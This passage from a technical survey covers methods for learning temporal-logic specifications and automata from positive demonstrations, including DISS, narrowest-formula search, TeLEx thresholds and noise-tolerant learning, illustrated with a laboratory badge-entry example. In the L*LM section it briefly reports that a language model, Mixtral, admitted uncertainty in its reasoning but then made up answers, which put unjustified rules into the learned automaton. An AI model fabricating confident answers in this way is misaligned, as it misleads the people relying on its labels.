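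4. Find the points where a run could branch off from the demonstrations, and calculate how much a change at each point would affect the surprise. Pick one, favouring those with a large effect.
5. Use the policy to sample a run that branches off there, and give it the opposite label to the automaton's verdict.

The program also drops labels at random, with probability 1/20, and every 30 iterations it goes back to one of the best automata so far. At the end it outputs the automata it has visited, and the one with the lowest score is its best explanation.

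### Which label the program flips

Each branching point has a value that combines the values of all the actions that would depart from the demonstrations there. The doctoral thesis *Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2022) gives an example with three actions worth 1 each. The demonstrator takes one. The other two have a combined value of ln(e + e), or about 1.69, so the policy gives the chosen action a probability of one third. If the combined value of the other two fell to 1, that probability would rise to one half, and the demonstration would be less surprising.

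A change at one point also affects the predictions for every earlier choice. The total effect on the surprise of slightly raising the value of branching point k has a simple form:

effect = sum, over the demonstrator's choices, of (chance of leaving at k before the choice − chance of leaving at k after it)

The sign of the result determines the label:

- If the effect is positive, a lower value would reduce the surprise. The program samples a run that the automaton accepts and labels it a failure.
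- If the effect is negative, a higher value would reduce the surprise. The program samples a run that the automaton rejects and labels it a success.

The first case explains why the demonstrator didn't take a shortcut, and the second explains why they took a risk. For example, walking beside a ledge looks less reckless if a robot that slips can still complete the task.

### Surprise in the laboratory

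In the laboratory, the program only conjectures failures. Nothing happens by chance and both demonstrations are complete, so most terms in the sum cancel, and the rest equal twice the chance of leaving the demonstrations at that point, which can't be negative. The learner must therefore know from the start that bew and bwe are successes, since otherwise an automaton that rejects everything would fit every label.

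Suppose the current candidate is F b AND F e, which ignores the order of b and e. Seven of the ten unseen traces it accepts differ from the demonstrations starting at the first step, so that branching point has the largest effect. In six of those seven, the visitor enters before showing a badge. The program therefore has a good chance of choosing a near miss such as ebw, which would eliminate the candidate.

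The seventh trace, wbe, is a success. If the learner reaches the intended formula, the only unseen traces it still accepts are the four successes bbe, beb, bee and wbe, so any further trace it conjectures to be a failure is actually a success.

Whether the search keeps such a mistake depends on the score. Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, give a formula for the size of an automaton with m states, f of them accepting, k kinds of event and z transitions that lead to a different state:

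size = 3 + 2 ln m + 2 ln k + (f + 1) ln m + z (ln k + 2 ln m)

The next table shows the results of applying it to a straightforward automaton for each laboratory formula. As in the grid-world experiments, an accepted run is worth 10, which makes it about 22,000 times as likely as a rejected one.

| Formula | Surprise of bew and bwe | Size ÷ 50 | Score | Score after adding wbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
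| true | 6.6 | 0.1 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| F e | 5.9 | 0.2 | 6.1 | 9.0 |
| F b AND F e | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| F e AND (NOT e U b), intended | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| b AND F e | 3.2 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 15.4 |
| b AND F e AND F w | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 13.0 |

After two demonstrations, the narrowest formula has the best score, as it did under the 2018 method. The size penalty is too small to prevent this. A third demonstration, wbe, greatly worsens the scores of both narrow formulas, because a fixed value of 10 makes it hard to treat the demonstration as a slip. But adding "and wait at some point" to the intended formula would give a score of about 4.5, so the learner would still choose a rule that is too narrow.

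Vazquez-Chanlatte acknowledges in the thesis that probability alone leads to overfitting, and argues that chance events reduce the problem. The learner has to reject more runs to make the demonstrator's actions look like the only good ones, but accept more to make them look safe. The laboratory has no chance events, so the learner there only has a reason to reject more runs.

### Two experiments with one or two demonstrations

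Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested DISS on the grid world in two ways. In the incremental experiment, they started the learner with the requirements that the robot avoid lava and reach a recharger, and with two traces that counted as successes. They then gave it one unfinished demonstration, the run with the slip. In the other experiment, they gave the learner only two complete, unlabelled demonstrations. One was the run with the slip, continued to a recharger, and the other went straight to a recharger.

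They compared DISS with two other searches. The first tried automata one by one, roughly from smallest to largest, up to 40 in the incremental experiment and 80 in the other. The second was DISS with branching points chosen at random. It still used the sign rule, so this comparison tested only whether favouring points with a large effect helps.

In the incremental experiment, DISS typically needed one or two iterations to find its best automaton, while the enumeration needed 13. Without prior knowledge, DISS needed between 10 and 30 iterations and again did much better than the enumeration. These results are medians of five runs, for versions that strongly favoured the most influential branching points. The search generally became less efficient as the choice of branching point became more random.

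Planning took 4 to 10 seconds for each new automaton and accounted for most of the running time. Thirty iterations would need at most about five minutes of planning. The enumeration also took about 15 seconds to list automata before it could evaluate any. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues counted iterations instead of seconds, which probably understates the advantage of DISS because it often returns to an automaton whose policy it has already calculated.

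The results show that the search is efficient, but they cover only one map and one task, and the demonstration happened to include an informative accident. A robot that avoids the water never shows what it would do when wet. In a later chapter of the thesis, Vazquez-Chanlatte generated demonstrations from a robot that was simply doing the same task, and these gave little or no evidence for the drying rule. Demonstrations chosen to teach the task did reveal the rule, partly by including slips.

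### What the set-up contributed

Before learning from the traces, the program also simplified them by removing blank tiles and merging repeated colours, so crossing three water tiles in a row counted as one visit to water. Vazquez-Chanlatte reports that these steps were necessary for optimising the comparison methods. The steps also prevent the learner from adopting rules about how long the robot spends on blank tiles or how many water tiles it crosses in a row.

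The equivalent in the laboratory would be to remove waits and merge repeated events. Both demonstrations would then become "be", as would three of the unseen successes (bbe, bee and wbe). The 27 traces would reduce to seven, and beb would be the only success not demonstrated. The learner could no longer conclude that a wait is required or that the badge must come at the first step. This is a large improvement, but it depends on somebody knowing that waiting and immediate repetition don't matter.

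The learner would still prefer a false rule that forbids a second badge after entry, because the rule reduces the total surprise of the demonstrations from 3.6 to 3.2, while its extra transition in the automaton would add only about 0.07 to the score.

Another part of the set-up made it easier to learn to avoid lava. If a kind of tile appeared only in traces labelled as failures, the program added a rule that the robot must never touch it. A single conjectured failure that crossed lava could therefore be enough to forbid lava, provided no trace labelled as a success crossed it. The same step would wrongly forbid a harmless kind of tile that appeared only in failures.

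In both experiments, the best automaton included the rule about drying off before recharging. The automata differed from the correct one mainly in what they allowed after the robot reached a recharger. The time limit was 15 steps, and the layout made one recharger effectively the end of the run, so the demonstrations contained almost no evidence about what should happen next. Many of the alternatives had the same score. A robot using one of these automata on a different map, with time to continue after recharging, could break the intended rule.

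### Withdrawing a label

DISS can recover from a wrong negative, unlike a learner with fixed labels. Simulated annealing may reject the automaton that the label led to, the program may drop the label at random, or a reset may return the search to an earlier set of labels. In the thesis, Vazquez-Chanlatte calls the conjectures "pseudo counterexamples" and says that the search must not treat them as facts.

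However, the search tends to abandon a wrong label only if the label makes the score worse. If the program labels wbe a failure and adopts b AND F e, the score improves from 4.0 to 3.7, so the program may drop the label by chance but will tend to return to the narrower rule. Even revised labels still depend on the same model of the demonstrator.

That model leaves out any motive unrelated to the task. Suppose the operator sent the robot over the drying tile to check that the tile worked. The detour would be just as surprising as before, and the program would still label the direct path a failure. DISS doesn't have to be told what the demonstrator is minimising, but this detour would mislead it just as the visitor's courtesy to the guard misleads a learner that compares costs.

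### When two actions do the same thing

DISS also assumes that no two actions available at the same point have the same effect. Vazquez-Chanlatte explains in the thesis that if this assumption is false, the program can label a genuine demonstration a failure.

Suppose a visitor can push the laboratory door open with either hand, and the trace records only the entry. In the demonstration bwe, the visitor uses the right hand. The program treats using the left hand as a departure from the demonstration at the last step. An automaton that accepts bwe gives both actions the same value, so it doesn't explain why the demonstrator didn't use the left hand. The program samples the left-handed run and labels it a failure. But that run's trace is also bwe, so the program has labeled the demonstration itself a failure.

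A later iteration may correct the label, but Vazquez-Chanlatte warns that such mistakes can seriously slow the search. Labelling the demonstrations as successes from the start should prevent this mistake, because the program avoids adding a label that no automaton can fit. But DISS is supposed to work with unlabelled demonstrations, some of which may be real failures caused by a slip.

The proposed repair starts by treating all the actions at each point as equivalent, so there are no branching points at first. When the search reaches an automaton that gives two of these actions different values, the program separates them, and the point can then become a branching point. The program would never separate pushing the door with the left hand from pushing it with the right, because the two would always have the same value. It would separate showing a badge from entering once the search reached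 an automaton that gave them different values.

The repair needs a list of the actions and outcomes available at each point. Vazquez-Chanlatte describes it but doesn't test it. It also doesn't cover every case in which two runs leave the same trace. For example, once the program has removed blank tiles, the automaton can't distinguish two routes to a recharger that cross different blank tiles, even though their first moves lead to different places and may have different values. Labeling one route a failure then labels the other a failure too, even if the other is the demonstration.

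### Later versions of the search

Lauffer and colleagues modified DISS to learn several small automata and accept a run only if all of them do, so "avoid lava" and "dry off before recharging" can be separate automata. With two demonstrations on the same grid, their version recovered the task exactly, while the original DISS had learned an automaton that allowed a sequence of tiles the task forbids. Their version needed fewer than 60 conjectured labels and took about as long as the original.

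The better result probably comes more from the new preference for separate rules than from better conjectures, since the demonstrations gave so little evidence about what may follow recharging. That preference suits tasks like this one, which consist of several independent rules. *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (2025) extends this part of the method to look for groups of automata with fewer states in total. It takes the labels as given, so it doesn't make the conjectures more reliable.

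*L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) adds a language model that answers questions about the task. The user describes the task in words and may leave out a rule. In each iteration, the learner looks for a trace on which two small automata disagree and asks the model whether the trace is a success. The model can answer yes, no or unsure. If it answers unsure, the learner asks about another trace. DISS supplies further labels from the demonstrations.

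They tested this on the grid world with the model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, allowing up to 32 questions per iteration. The learner often found an automaton that scored as well as the true one, and in many runs it found the true one exactly. The option to answer "unsure" helped. Without it, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure and then made up an answer, which put unjustified rules into the automaton.

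The demonstrations still mattered even when the description included all three rules, since the learner needed 5 to 15 iterations of DISS to find a good automaton. An example from one run lists nine labels conjectured from the demonstrations, all correct. They include the crucial failure, in which the robot goes from water to a recharger without drying off.

The same experiment also ran the original DISS, without querying the language model. None of those runs scored as well as the true automaton before the iteration limit. The 10 to 30 iterations in the 2021 experiment may therefore have led only to the best automaton the search could find, not to one that explained the demonstrations as well as the true task.

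## The narrowest formula and the tightest thresholds

DISS can conjecture failures only because it has a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions, and methods based on chance rates or costs need such a model too. A learner that prefers narrow formulas to broad ones doesn't need one. It replaces "true" with F e because F e accepts fewer traces, and it replaces F e as soon as it finds a narrower formula. Preferring narrow formulas is a form of one-class learning, which draws a boundary around a class using only examples of that class.

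The size principle gives a probabilistic reason for this preference, but the methods here adopt it as a rule. Roy and colleagues say their version needs no assumptions about the system that produced the traces. It still makes an assumption about the task, because it treats a trace as forbidden whenever a suitable formula can exclude it.

### A narrow formula of limited size

Taken to its limit, the preference is useless, because the narrowest formula of all accepts the demonstrations and nothing else. Avellaneda and Petrenko (2018), in *Inferring DFA without Negative Examples*, therefore combined it with a limit on size. They worked with deterministic finite automata, the same kind of machine that DISS learns, and limited the number of states. In work published in 2023, Roy and colleagues extended the idea to temporal formulas, with a limit n on the number of distinct subformulas. The learner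 must return a formula that meets three conditions:

- It accepts every demonstration.
- Its size is at most n.
- No other formula that meets the first two conditions is strictly stronger, meaning that it accepts only some of the same traces and no others.

Neider and Roy compare 12 groups of methods for learning temporal formulas. Only this one and the cost-based method of Chou and colleagues work from positive examples alone.

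The third condition often leaves several answers, because two formulas can each accept a trace that the other rejects. The next table gives some of the narrowest formulas for the laboratory demonstrations bew and bwe.

| Size limit n | A narrowest formula | Traces accepted | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | F e | 19 | 13 | 0 |
| 4 | b AND F e | 5 | 0 | 1 |
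| 4 | b AND F w | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | b AND F e AND F w | 2 | 0 | 4 |

With a limit of 2, the learner may return F e even though b accepts fewer than half as many traces. Neither formula is stronger, because F e accepts eww, which b rejects, and b accepts bww, which F e rejects.

The two answers for a limit of 4 are more worrying, because one of them, b AND F w, requires the visitor to show a badge first and to wait at some point, but does not require the visitor to enter. By the learner's criteria it is exactly as good as the other answer, b AND F e, because swapping e and w turns each of the two demonstrations, bew and bwe, into the other. Roy and colleagues look for only one narrowest formula and leave finding all of them to future work, so their learner could return either.

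The learner cannot return the intended formula from these demonstrations at any size limit. The intended formula has size 6, so a limit below 4 is too small for it. At a limit of 4 or more, the learner can use b AND F e, which is strictly stronger than the intended formula. At 7 or more, it has to return a formula that accepts only the two demonstrations.

### The search and its negative words

Roy and colleagues describe a counterexample-guided algorithm for finding such a formula. The program keeps a best formula so far, a list of negative words (traces that the next formula must reject) and a list of discarded formulas. It starts with "true" and two empty lists. In each round, a constraint solver proposes a formula of size n or less that accepts every demonstration, rejects every negative word and isn't on the discard list. What happens next depends on how the proposal compares with the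 best formula:

- If both accept exactly the same traces, the program discards the proposal.
- If the proposal is strictly stronger, it becomes the new best formula. The program finds a trace that the old formula accepts and the new one rejects, and adds it to the negative words. This eliminates the old formula.
- Otherwise, the proposal accepts some trace that the best formula rejects. The program adds that trace to the negative words, which eliminates the proposal.

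When the solver can't propose anything else, the program returns the best formula. (The paper's account of a faster variant describes the trace in the last case the other way round, as one that the best formula accepts and the proposal rejects. Such a trace couldn't eliminate the proposal, which already rejects it, so the version above must be the right one.)

The negative words can't make the search miss a narrower formula, because the current best formula rejects all of them and any narrower formula must too.

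In the laboratory with a limit of 4, the solver might first propose F e. This is stronger than "true", so it becomes the best formula, and the program adds a visit without an entry, such as www. The solver might then propose b, which is neither stronger than F e nor equivalent to it, so the program adds bww, which b accepts and F e rejects. If the solver next proposes b AND F e, that becomes the best formula, and the program needs a trace that F e accepts and b AND F e rejects. Of the 14 such traces, 13 are failures and one, wbe, is a success.

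If the program happens to pick wbe, a good visit ends up among the negative words. This isn't an error in the algorithm, because the negative words only steer the search and nobody has judged them. Anyone who reused them as examples of failure would be adding invented negatives, some of them wrong.

Avellaneda and Petrenko had searched for automata in a similar way, but only negative words guided their solver, so many of its proposals were no narrower than the current automaton. For automata, Roy and colleagues replaced the negative words with a constraint that each proposal accept strictly less than the current automaton, so every proposal is an improvement. On samples from 28 random automata, this needed on average about a seventh as many rounds as Avellaneda and Petrenko's 2018 method, but took slightly longer (the average ratio of running times was 1.09) because each round was much slower.

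The same method is harder to apply to formulas. The solver has to find a trace that the current best formula accepts and the proposed formula rejects, and in theory that trace may need as many as 2^(2^(n+1)) steps. For n = 10 this is 2^2048, a number with 617 digits. The faster variant, which Roy and colleagues call semi-symbolic, therefore combines a direct constraint with negative words. In the experiments, they let the solver consider only traces of up to eight steps. They acknowledge that the variant then no longer solves the stated problem. The search may stop too early if a narrower formula differs from the current one only on longer traces.

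### Tests on common patterns and a drone

Roy and colleagues tested both algorithms on 12 patterns that are common in software verification, such as "once p has happened, q never happens". For each pattern, they generated 10,000 ten-step traces that satisfy it. They set a size limit of 10 and a time limit of 1,000 seconds. The semi-symbolic algorithm was on average about 2.7 times as fast as the counterexample-guided one.

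The semi-symbolic algorithm learned a formula at least as specific as the true pattern in 5 of the 12 cases, and the counterexample-guided algorithm did so in 3. In the other cases, the learned formula accepted at least one trace that the true pattern rejects. This is a poor result for methods designed to find narrow formulas, especially with so many examples.

There are several possible reasons, and the experiment doesn't separate them. One is that a narrowest formula need not lie inside the true one, as b AND F w shows. Two of the patterns, as written, have 17 and 19 distinct subformulas, over the limit of 10. The eight-step horizon may have stopped the semi-symbolic search too early, and the other algorithm probably ran out of time more often. Roy and colleagues don't report how many of the learned formulas were equivalent to the true pattern, so some of the five successes may be too narrow.

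They then applied the algorithms to 10,000 traces from a simulated drone, which they divided into three clusters. Two of the learned formulas were:

- (F glide) → (G glide): the drone either glides throughout or never glides.
- G (yaw → roll): whenever the drone changes its yaw angle (its heading), it also changes its roll angle (its sideways tilt).

The formulas are short and easy to read. Gaglione, Roy and colleagues (2022) report in *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* that the first took 36 seconds to find. The clusters were meant to represent different flying strategies, but they were not separable, and the formulas described the whole dataset.

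There was no correct formula to compare these with, so their value depends on the purpose. An engineer can learn something from them about how this drone flies, which fits Roy and colleagues' aim of explaining systems whose inner workings are hidden. If they were used as requirements, a drone that flew under power and then glided in to land would fail them, although nothing in the data suggests that this is wrong.

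### The size limit in place of negative examples

One-class learning has no failures to rule out formulas that are too broad, so the learner rules them out by preferring narrower ones. The limit n keeps it from simply listing the examples. The learner therefore depends on n, rather than on failures, to decide how far to generalise beyond the demonstrations.

The laboratory table shows how much depends on the limit. Suppose the learner returns F e with a limit of 2 and b AND F e with a limit of 4. Raising the limit from 2 to 4 then has the same effect as labelling 14 visits as failures, 13 correctly and one wrongly. Raising it to 7 excludes three more visits (bbe, beb and bee), all of them successes, although no one has looked at any of the 17 excluded visits.

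More demonstrations help if the size bound n is large enough to include the correct candidate. Avellaneda and Petrenko point out that their two changes make the problem identifiable in the limit, despite Gold's theorem, because bounding the size leaves only finitely many candidates. Once demonstrations have ruled out every candidate that wrongly rejects a success, the correct one is the narrowest left.

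In the laboratory, any limit of 6 or more will therefore give the right answer once the visitor has performed all six successful visits. Before that, a limit above 6 can give the wrong answer. Suppose the visitor has performed only bew, bwe and wbe. A limit of 7 allows the formula w U (b AND X (w U e)), which means that the visitor may wait, then shows a badge, may wait again, and then enters. This formula accepts every successful visit except bbe, so it is strictly stronger than the intended formula and wrongly forbids showing the badge twice before entering. At this stage, only a limit of 6 could give the right answer.

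If n is too large, the learner needs more varied demonstrations, and the learned formula stays too narrow if the demonstrator has habits. If n is too small, the learner cannot find the intended formula, however many demonstrations it gets.

In *Planning and Specification Problems for Multi-Robot Systems, Powered by Formal Methods*, Gavran (2022) reports experiments that show both effects. They use a related method, developed with Rüdiger Ehlers and Daniel Neider, that learns a restricted kind of automaton made of chains, each describing one way for a run to fail. The method adds every chain of up to n states that doesn't reject a demonstration. Unlike Avellaneda and Petrenko's method, it gives exactly one set of accepted traces for each n, and increasing n never enlarges that set.

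Gavran tested the method on ten properties of an industrial standard for communication between parts of a chip, with 50,000 generated runs for each. The learner recovered all ten exactly when given the right chain length, which was two states for nine properties and three for the tenth. With a limit of two, it returned a rule for the tenth that was too broad.

Allowing longer chains than necessary slowed the learner. For one property, raising the limit from two to three increased the running time from 0.6 seconds to 119, and for another the program ran out of time after ten minutes. With only a few hundred traces, the learner often didn't finish, because so many chains were still consistent with the data that the automaton became enormous. Gavran concludes that the method works well with many traces but not with few, and that choosing n automatically is still an open problem.

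A few demonstrations would have the same effect in the laboratory. If each visit continued with endless waiting, the intended rule would need chains of at most two states. But the learner would also add the chain "the first step is not a badge", because neither demonstration contradicts it.

Most work since then has tried to make the search faster. Instead of comparing two automata with each other, Bordais and Neider (2026), in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*, count the traces of length up to 2n − 2 that each accepts. They prove that an automaton with the lowest count is also a narrowest one in the earlier sense. Counting makes any two automata comparable. Applied to laboratory formulas with a limit of 2, it would rank b, with nine traces, ahead of F e, with 19. The formulas b AND F e and b AND F w would tie, with five each.

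Bordais and Neider also prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some automaton with at most n states accepts all the demonstrations and no more than a given number of traces in total. This was the first such result for learning from positive examples alone. It implies that a binary search over the count needs only polynomially many solver calls, whereas the best known bound for Roy and colleagues' automaton algorithm is exponential.

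In practice the older algorithm was still far faster on the same 28 samples, and it rarely needed more than about 20 rounds. Counting was more useful for finding a good starting point. In three of the ten hardest cases, a quick random search for an automaton with a low count, followed by the older algorithm, was clearly faster overall, but none of these results makes it easier to choose n.

### Signals, thresholds and margins

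Many recordings consist of numbers, such as the speed of a car or the height of a robot's gripper. Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, describes such recordings with statements that compare a number with a threshold, such as "speed < 50". Its temporal operators usually have a time window, so F[0,10] means "at some point in the next ten steps" and G[0,10] means "throughout the next ten steps".

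A signal can satisfy such a formula comfortably or only just. The margin is called robustness, and it is positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if the signal violates it. The calculation works from the inside out:

- For "speed < 50", the robustness at each step is 50 minus the speed.
- NOT reverses the sign.
- AND takes the smaller of two values, and OR takes the larger.
- G takes the smallest value in its time window, and F takes the largest.

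Suppose a car's speed at three successive steps is 30, 38 and 42 km/h. For the rule that the speed must always stay below 50, the margins are 20, 12 and 8, so the robustness is 8. For the rule that the speed must fall below 35 at some point, the margins are 5, −3 and −7, so the robustness is 5. The robustness of both rules joined by AND is also 5.

Learning a threshold from successes alone raises the same problem as learning a formula. The rule "speed always below θ" accepts a drive with a top speed of 42 for any θ above 42, including 500. If the user supplies the rule and leaves only θ to be learned, the formula's size is already fixed, so no limit n is needed. Lowering θ makes the formula narrower, and the narrowest formula that accepts every demonstration sets θ just above the highest recorded speed.

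### How TeLEx measures tightness

Susmit Jha and colleagues presented TeLEx, a program that fills in such blanks, in 2017 and described it more fully in 2019. The user supplies a template, which is a formula with missing numbers, and the program looks for values for which the demonstrations barely satisfy the formula.

Simply minimising the robustness wouldn't work, because the lowest values belong to formulas that the demonstrations violate. TeLEx instead uses a smooth function that is highest at a small positive margin. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes*, give it as

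tightness = 1 ÷ (r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r)

where r is the robustness and β is a number that the user chooses. With β = 20 it takes these values:

| Robustness r | −0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightness | −0.97 | 0 | 1.44 | 4.14 | 2.57 | 1.39 | 0.63 |

The curve rises steeply from zero to its peak near 0.15, then falls more gently. An optimiser that follows the slope will therefore lower a threshold that is too loose and raise one that is too close to the data. The peak is at about (ln β)/β, so a larger β moves it closer to the boundary. With β = 100, it is at about 0.05.

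### A cautious driver's speed limit

Suppose a careful driver's top speed is 42 km/h on a road with a limit of 50 km/h. With the template "speed always below θ" and β = 20, the best value of θ is the top speed plus 0.15, which is 42.15 if the log records speeds in km/h. Someone driving at 45 km/h would break this learned limit, even though that speed is legal.

If the log of the same drive records speeds as a fraction of 100 km/h, the same calculation gives 0.42 + 0.15 = 0.57, or 57 km/h, so the rule permits speeding. Some combination of units and β would give exactly 50 km/h, but only someone who already knew the limit could choose it.

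More drives help only if some of them come close to the limit. If top speeds were spread evenly between 0 and 50 km/h, the highest of ten would be about 45 on average, and the highest of 100 would be above 49. But if a careful driver never exceeds 42, the highest speed will still be 42 after a thousand drives. A single bad recording can also make the threshold too high. If a faulty sensor once reports 90 km/h, a threshold that accepts every demonstration has to be above 90.

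The template also determines which of a driver's habits the learner turns into rules. Given the template "speed always above θ" and a driver who never dropped below 20 on an empty road, the learner would set a minimum speed of nearly 20, and a car that stopped for a pedestrian would violate it. TeLEx doesn't check whether a minimum speed makes sense, because the user asked for one.

A template with two blanks may not have a single tightest answer. One example is the template "within T seconds, the speed falls below θ", fitted to a car that slows to 40 km/h after one second and to 20 after three. The learner can choose one second and a threshold just above 40, or three seconds and a threshold just above 20, and neither rule implies the other. This may explain why the box that TeLEx returned in Chou and colleagues' small comparison depended on where its search ended up, since a box has several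 boundaries to adjust.

### Tightening the formulas for many classes

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues applied the same function to a problem with several classes of behaviour, such as ships that sail into a harbour and ships that turn back. Each class has its own formula, which its members should satisfy and members of other classes should violate. The other classes therefore provide labelled counterexamples from the start, and the learner uses tightness only to adjust the result.

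During training, the program first learns formulas that distinguish the classes. It then adjusts only the thresholds, keeping each formula's structure and time windows, so that members of each class satisfy their own formula by a margin near 0.15. This target is about 15% of the observed range, because the program rescales every signal to run from 0 to 1 over the training data.

Tightening thresholds alone can make some members violate their own formula. Suppose three drives have top speeds of 38, 40 and 72 km/h, expressed as fractions of 100 km/h, and share one threshold. A threshold of 54 km/h puts the two slower drives close to the peak, for a total tightness of 8.2, even though the fast drive violates the rule and contributes nothing. Any threshold that accepts all three gives at most about 7.1. Wang and colleagues therefore penalize violated formulas. They also penalize confusing the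 classes and moving thresholds far from their original values.

They tested the method on 2,000 ship tracks in three classes, 17,500 synthetic tracks in seven classes, and 3,620 recordings of a robot arm doing 12 tasks. The next table shows the results on test data before and after tightening.

| Data | Right class | Own formula satisfied | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | 98.0% → 96.0% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 0.24 → 0.13 |
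| Synthetic tracks | 99.6% → 99.5% | 96.6% → 94.4% | 0.34 → 0.33 |
| Robot arm | 90.1% → 89.5% | 71.7% → 70.8% | 0.20 → 0.19 |

Tightening worked as intended only on the ships. Their average margin fell partly because more ships violated their formula, but the formulas also became tighter for the ships that still satisfied them, and the upper quartile of the ships' margins fell from 0.31 to 0.16. After tightening, about one ship in eight violated the formula for its own class, compared with one in 13 before. With a weaker penalty for violations, the formulas became tighter still, and nearly one ship in four violated its own. On the other two datasets, the selection rules picked a version from just after the start of tightening, so hardly anything changed.

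These violations come from known members of the class. In a method that learns only from successes, they would be successes that the formula rejects, and there would be no reason to expect fewer of them. The margin that makes a formula informative also makes it less likely to reject the next ordinary example.

A wrong threshold can also go unnoticed when a formula is judged only by classification accuracy. For the robot's "rotate" task, the learned height requirement lay slightly outside the range of the recordings, so the formula, used as a specification, rejected every test recording. The program still put 71% of them in the right class, because it chooses the class whose requirements a recording comes closest to meeting. Wang and colleagues also have the program return a set of possible classes, with a guaranteed chance of including the right one, but this guarantee doesn't cover whether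 the formula is satisfied.

For the synthetic tracks, tracks from other classes served as counterexamples to each class's formula. Without any penalty for satisfying another class's formula, every track satisfied every class's formula, and the formulas were nearly as uninformative as "true". With a full penalty, some classes had no members that satisfied their own formula, because some classes in this dataset meet all the requirements of others. A track can then be a good example of two classes but be labeled with only one, so treating it as a failure for the other is a wrong negative. Wang and colleagues reduced the weight of these labels to a tenth, which kept both accuracy and satisfaction high.

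## Finding and correcting wrong negatives

Wang and colleagues reduced the weight of doubtful labels, which limits the damage from wrong negatives but doesn't identify them. Formula learners can similarly ignore a few labels. They can also estimate how many invented negatives are really successes, or get real labels from a teacher or a running program. A check that takes less work is to learn the formula again under different assumptions and see which rules remain.

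### Allowing some labels to be wrong

Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, let the user choose a tolerance, and look for the smallest formula that misclassifies at most that share of the traces. They use a MaxSAT solver, a program that receives two kinds of logical condition. It must satisfy all the hard conditions. The soft ones have weights, and it satisfies as much of their total weight as it can. The search works as follows:

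1. Start with formulas of size 1.
2. Write hard conditions that describe a formula of this size and work out its verdict on every trace.
3. Add a soft condition for each trace, which holds if the verdict matches the label. The weights add up to 1.
4. Ask the solver for the best formula. If the conditions it breaks weigh no more than the tolerance, return it. Otherwise, increase the size by one and repeat.

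The test used 148 sets of traces generated from common verification patterns, with 12 to 1,000 traces in each set. Each set also had a noisy copy, in which up to 5% of the labels were reversed at random. Each run was limited to 15 minutes.

| Tolerance | Timeouts, clean labels | Timeouts, noisy labels | Average formula size, clean | Average formula size, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 36 | 124 | 3.76 | 5.96 |
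| 5% | 27 | 87 | 2.86 | 2.95 |
| 10% | 26 | 40 | 2.59 | 2.54 |

Without tolerance, a few wrong labels made the learner time out on 84% of the sets. A variant that combines small formulas in a decision tree had only 38 timeouts on the noisy sets, but its formulas averaged 57 in size. Gaglione and colleagues measured speed and size, not how often the learner recovered the original pattern. Tolerance can also make formulas too simple. When all the labels are correct, any formula smaller than the smallest one that fits them all must misclassify some examples.

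Tolerance suits this kind of noise because randomly reversed labels affect successes and failures alike, and a short formula is unlikely to reproduce them. But the intended formula accepts every wrong negative, so a narrower formula that rejects some of them can appear more accurate.

Suppose a generator draws 20 of the 25 undemonstrated laboratory visits at random and labels them all failures.

| Formula | Undemonstrated visits accepted | Expected labels contradicted, out of 20 |
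|---|---|---|
| F b AND F e | 10 | 8.0 |
| F e AND (NOT e U b), intended | 4 | 3.2 |
| b AND F e | 3 | 2.4 |
| b AND F e AND F w | 0 | 0 |

Any draw would produce this order. Every visit that b AND F e accepts also satisfies the intended formula, so the narrower formula never contradicts more of the invented labels than the intended one does. It is also smaller, so no level of tolerance will make the learner choose the intended formula.

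A high tolerance can also let the learner reject every demonstration. With two demonstrations and 20 negatives, the intended formula contradicts about 15% of the labels, while the demonstrations make up only 9%. A learner that tolerates 15% could therefore return b AND e, which no visit satisfies because each step has only one event. Gaglione and colleagues describe a similar case with one success and 99 failures, where "false" classifies 99% of the traces correctly. For their decision trees, they therefore give the successes half the total weight. In the laboratory, this would rule out b AND e, but b AND F e would still have a lower error than the intended formula, 6% compared with 8%.

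*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* allows for errors in the traces instead of the labels. It groups each trace with its possible corrections, and the formula has to classify only one member of each group correctly. If each group contains all the visits that differ from the trace in one event, the intended formula fits even the wrong negatives, because changing one event can turn each of them into a failure. For example, changing the badge in wbe to a wait gives wwe. But the formula b, which requires only that a visit start with a badge, also fits, because changing the first event of any visit that starts with a badge gives one that doesn't. The learner would return b because it is smaller than the intended formula.

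### Treating invented negatives as a mixture

Positive-unlabelled learning leaves the generated traces unlabelled and treats them as a mixture of successes and failures. It estimates how many failures a formula accepts by subtracting the number of successes it should accept from the total number of generated traces it accepts.

*A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) gives the general formula. Let π be the share of successes among the unlabelled traces. If every mistake counts equally, the risk, or expected share of traces misclassified, is

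risk = π × (share of demonstrations rejected) + [share of unlabelled traces accepted − π × (share of demonstrations accepted)]

The first term estimates the successes that the formula wrongly rejects, and the bracket estimates the failures that it wrongly accepts. The whole estimate is correct on average if the demonstrations are a random sample of the successes. The size principle relies on the same assumption about the examples, but here the learner must also know π.

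In the laboratory example, let the unlabelled traces be all 27 visits, so π is 6/27. The formulas below accept both demonstrations, so the first term is zero.

| Formula | Estimated risk | Estimate after clipping | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| F b AND F e | 6/27 | 6/27 | 6/27 |
| F e AND (NOT e U b), intended | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b AND F e | −1/27 | 0 | 1/27 |
| b AND F e AND F w | −4/27 | 0 | 4/27 |

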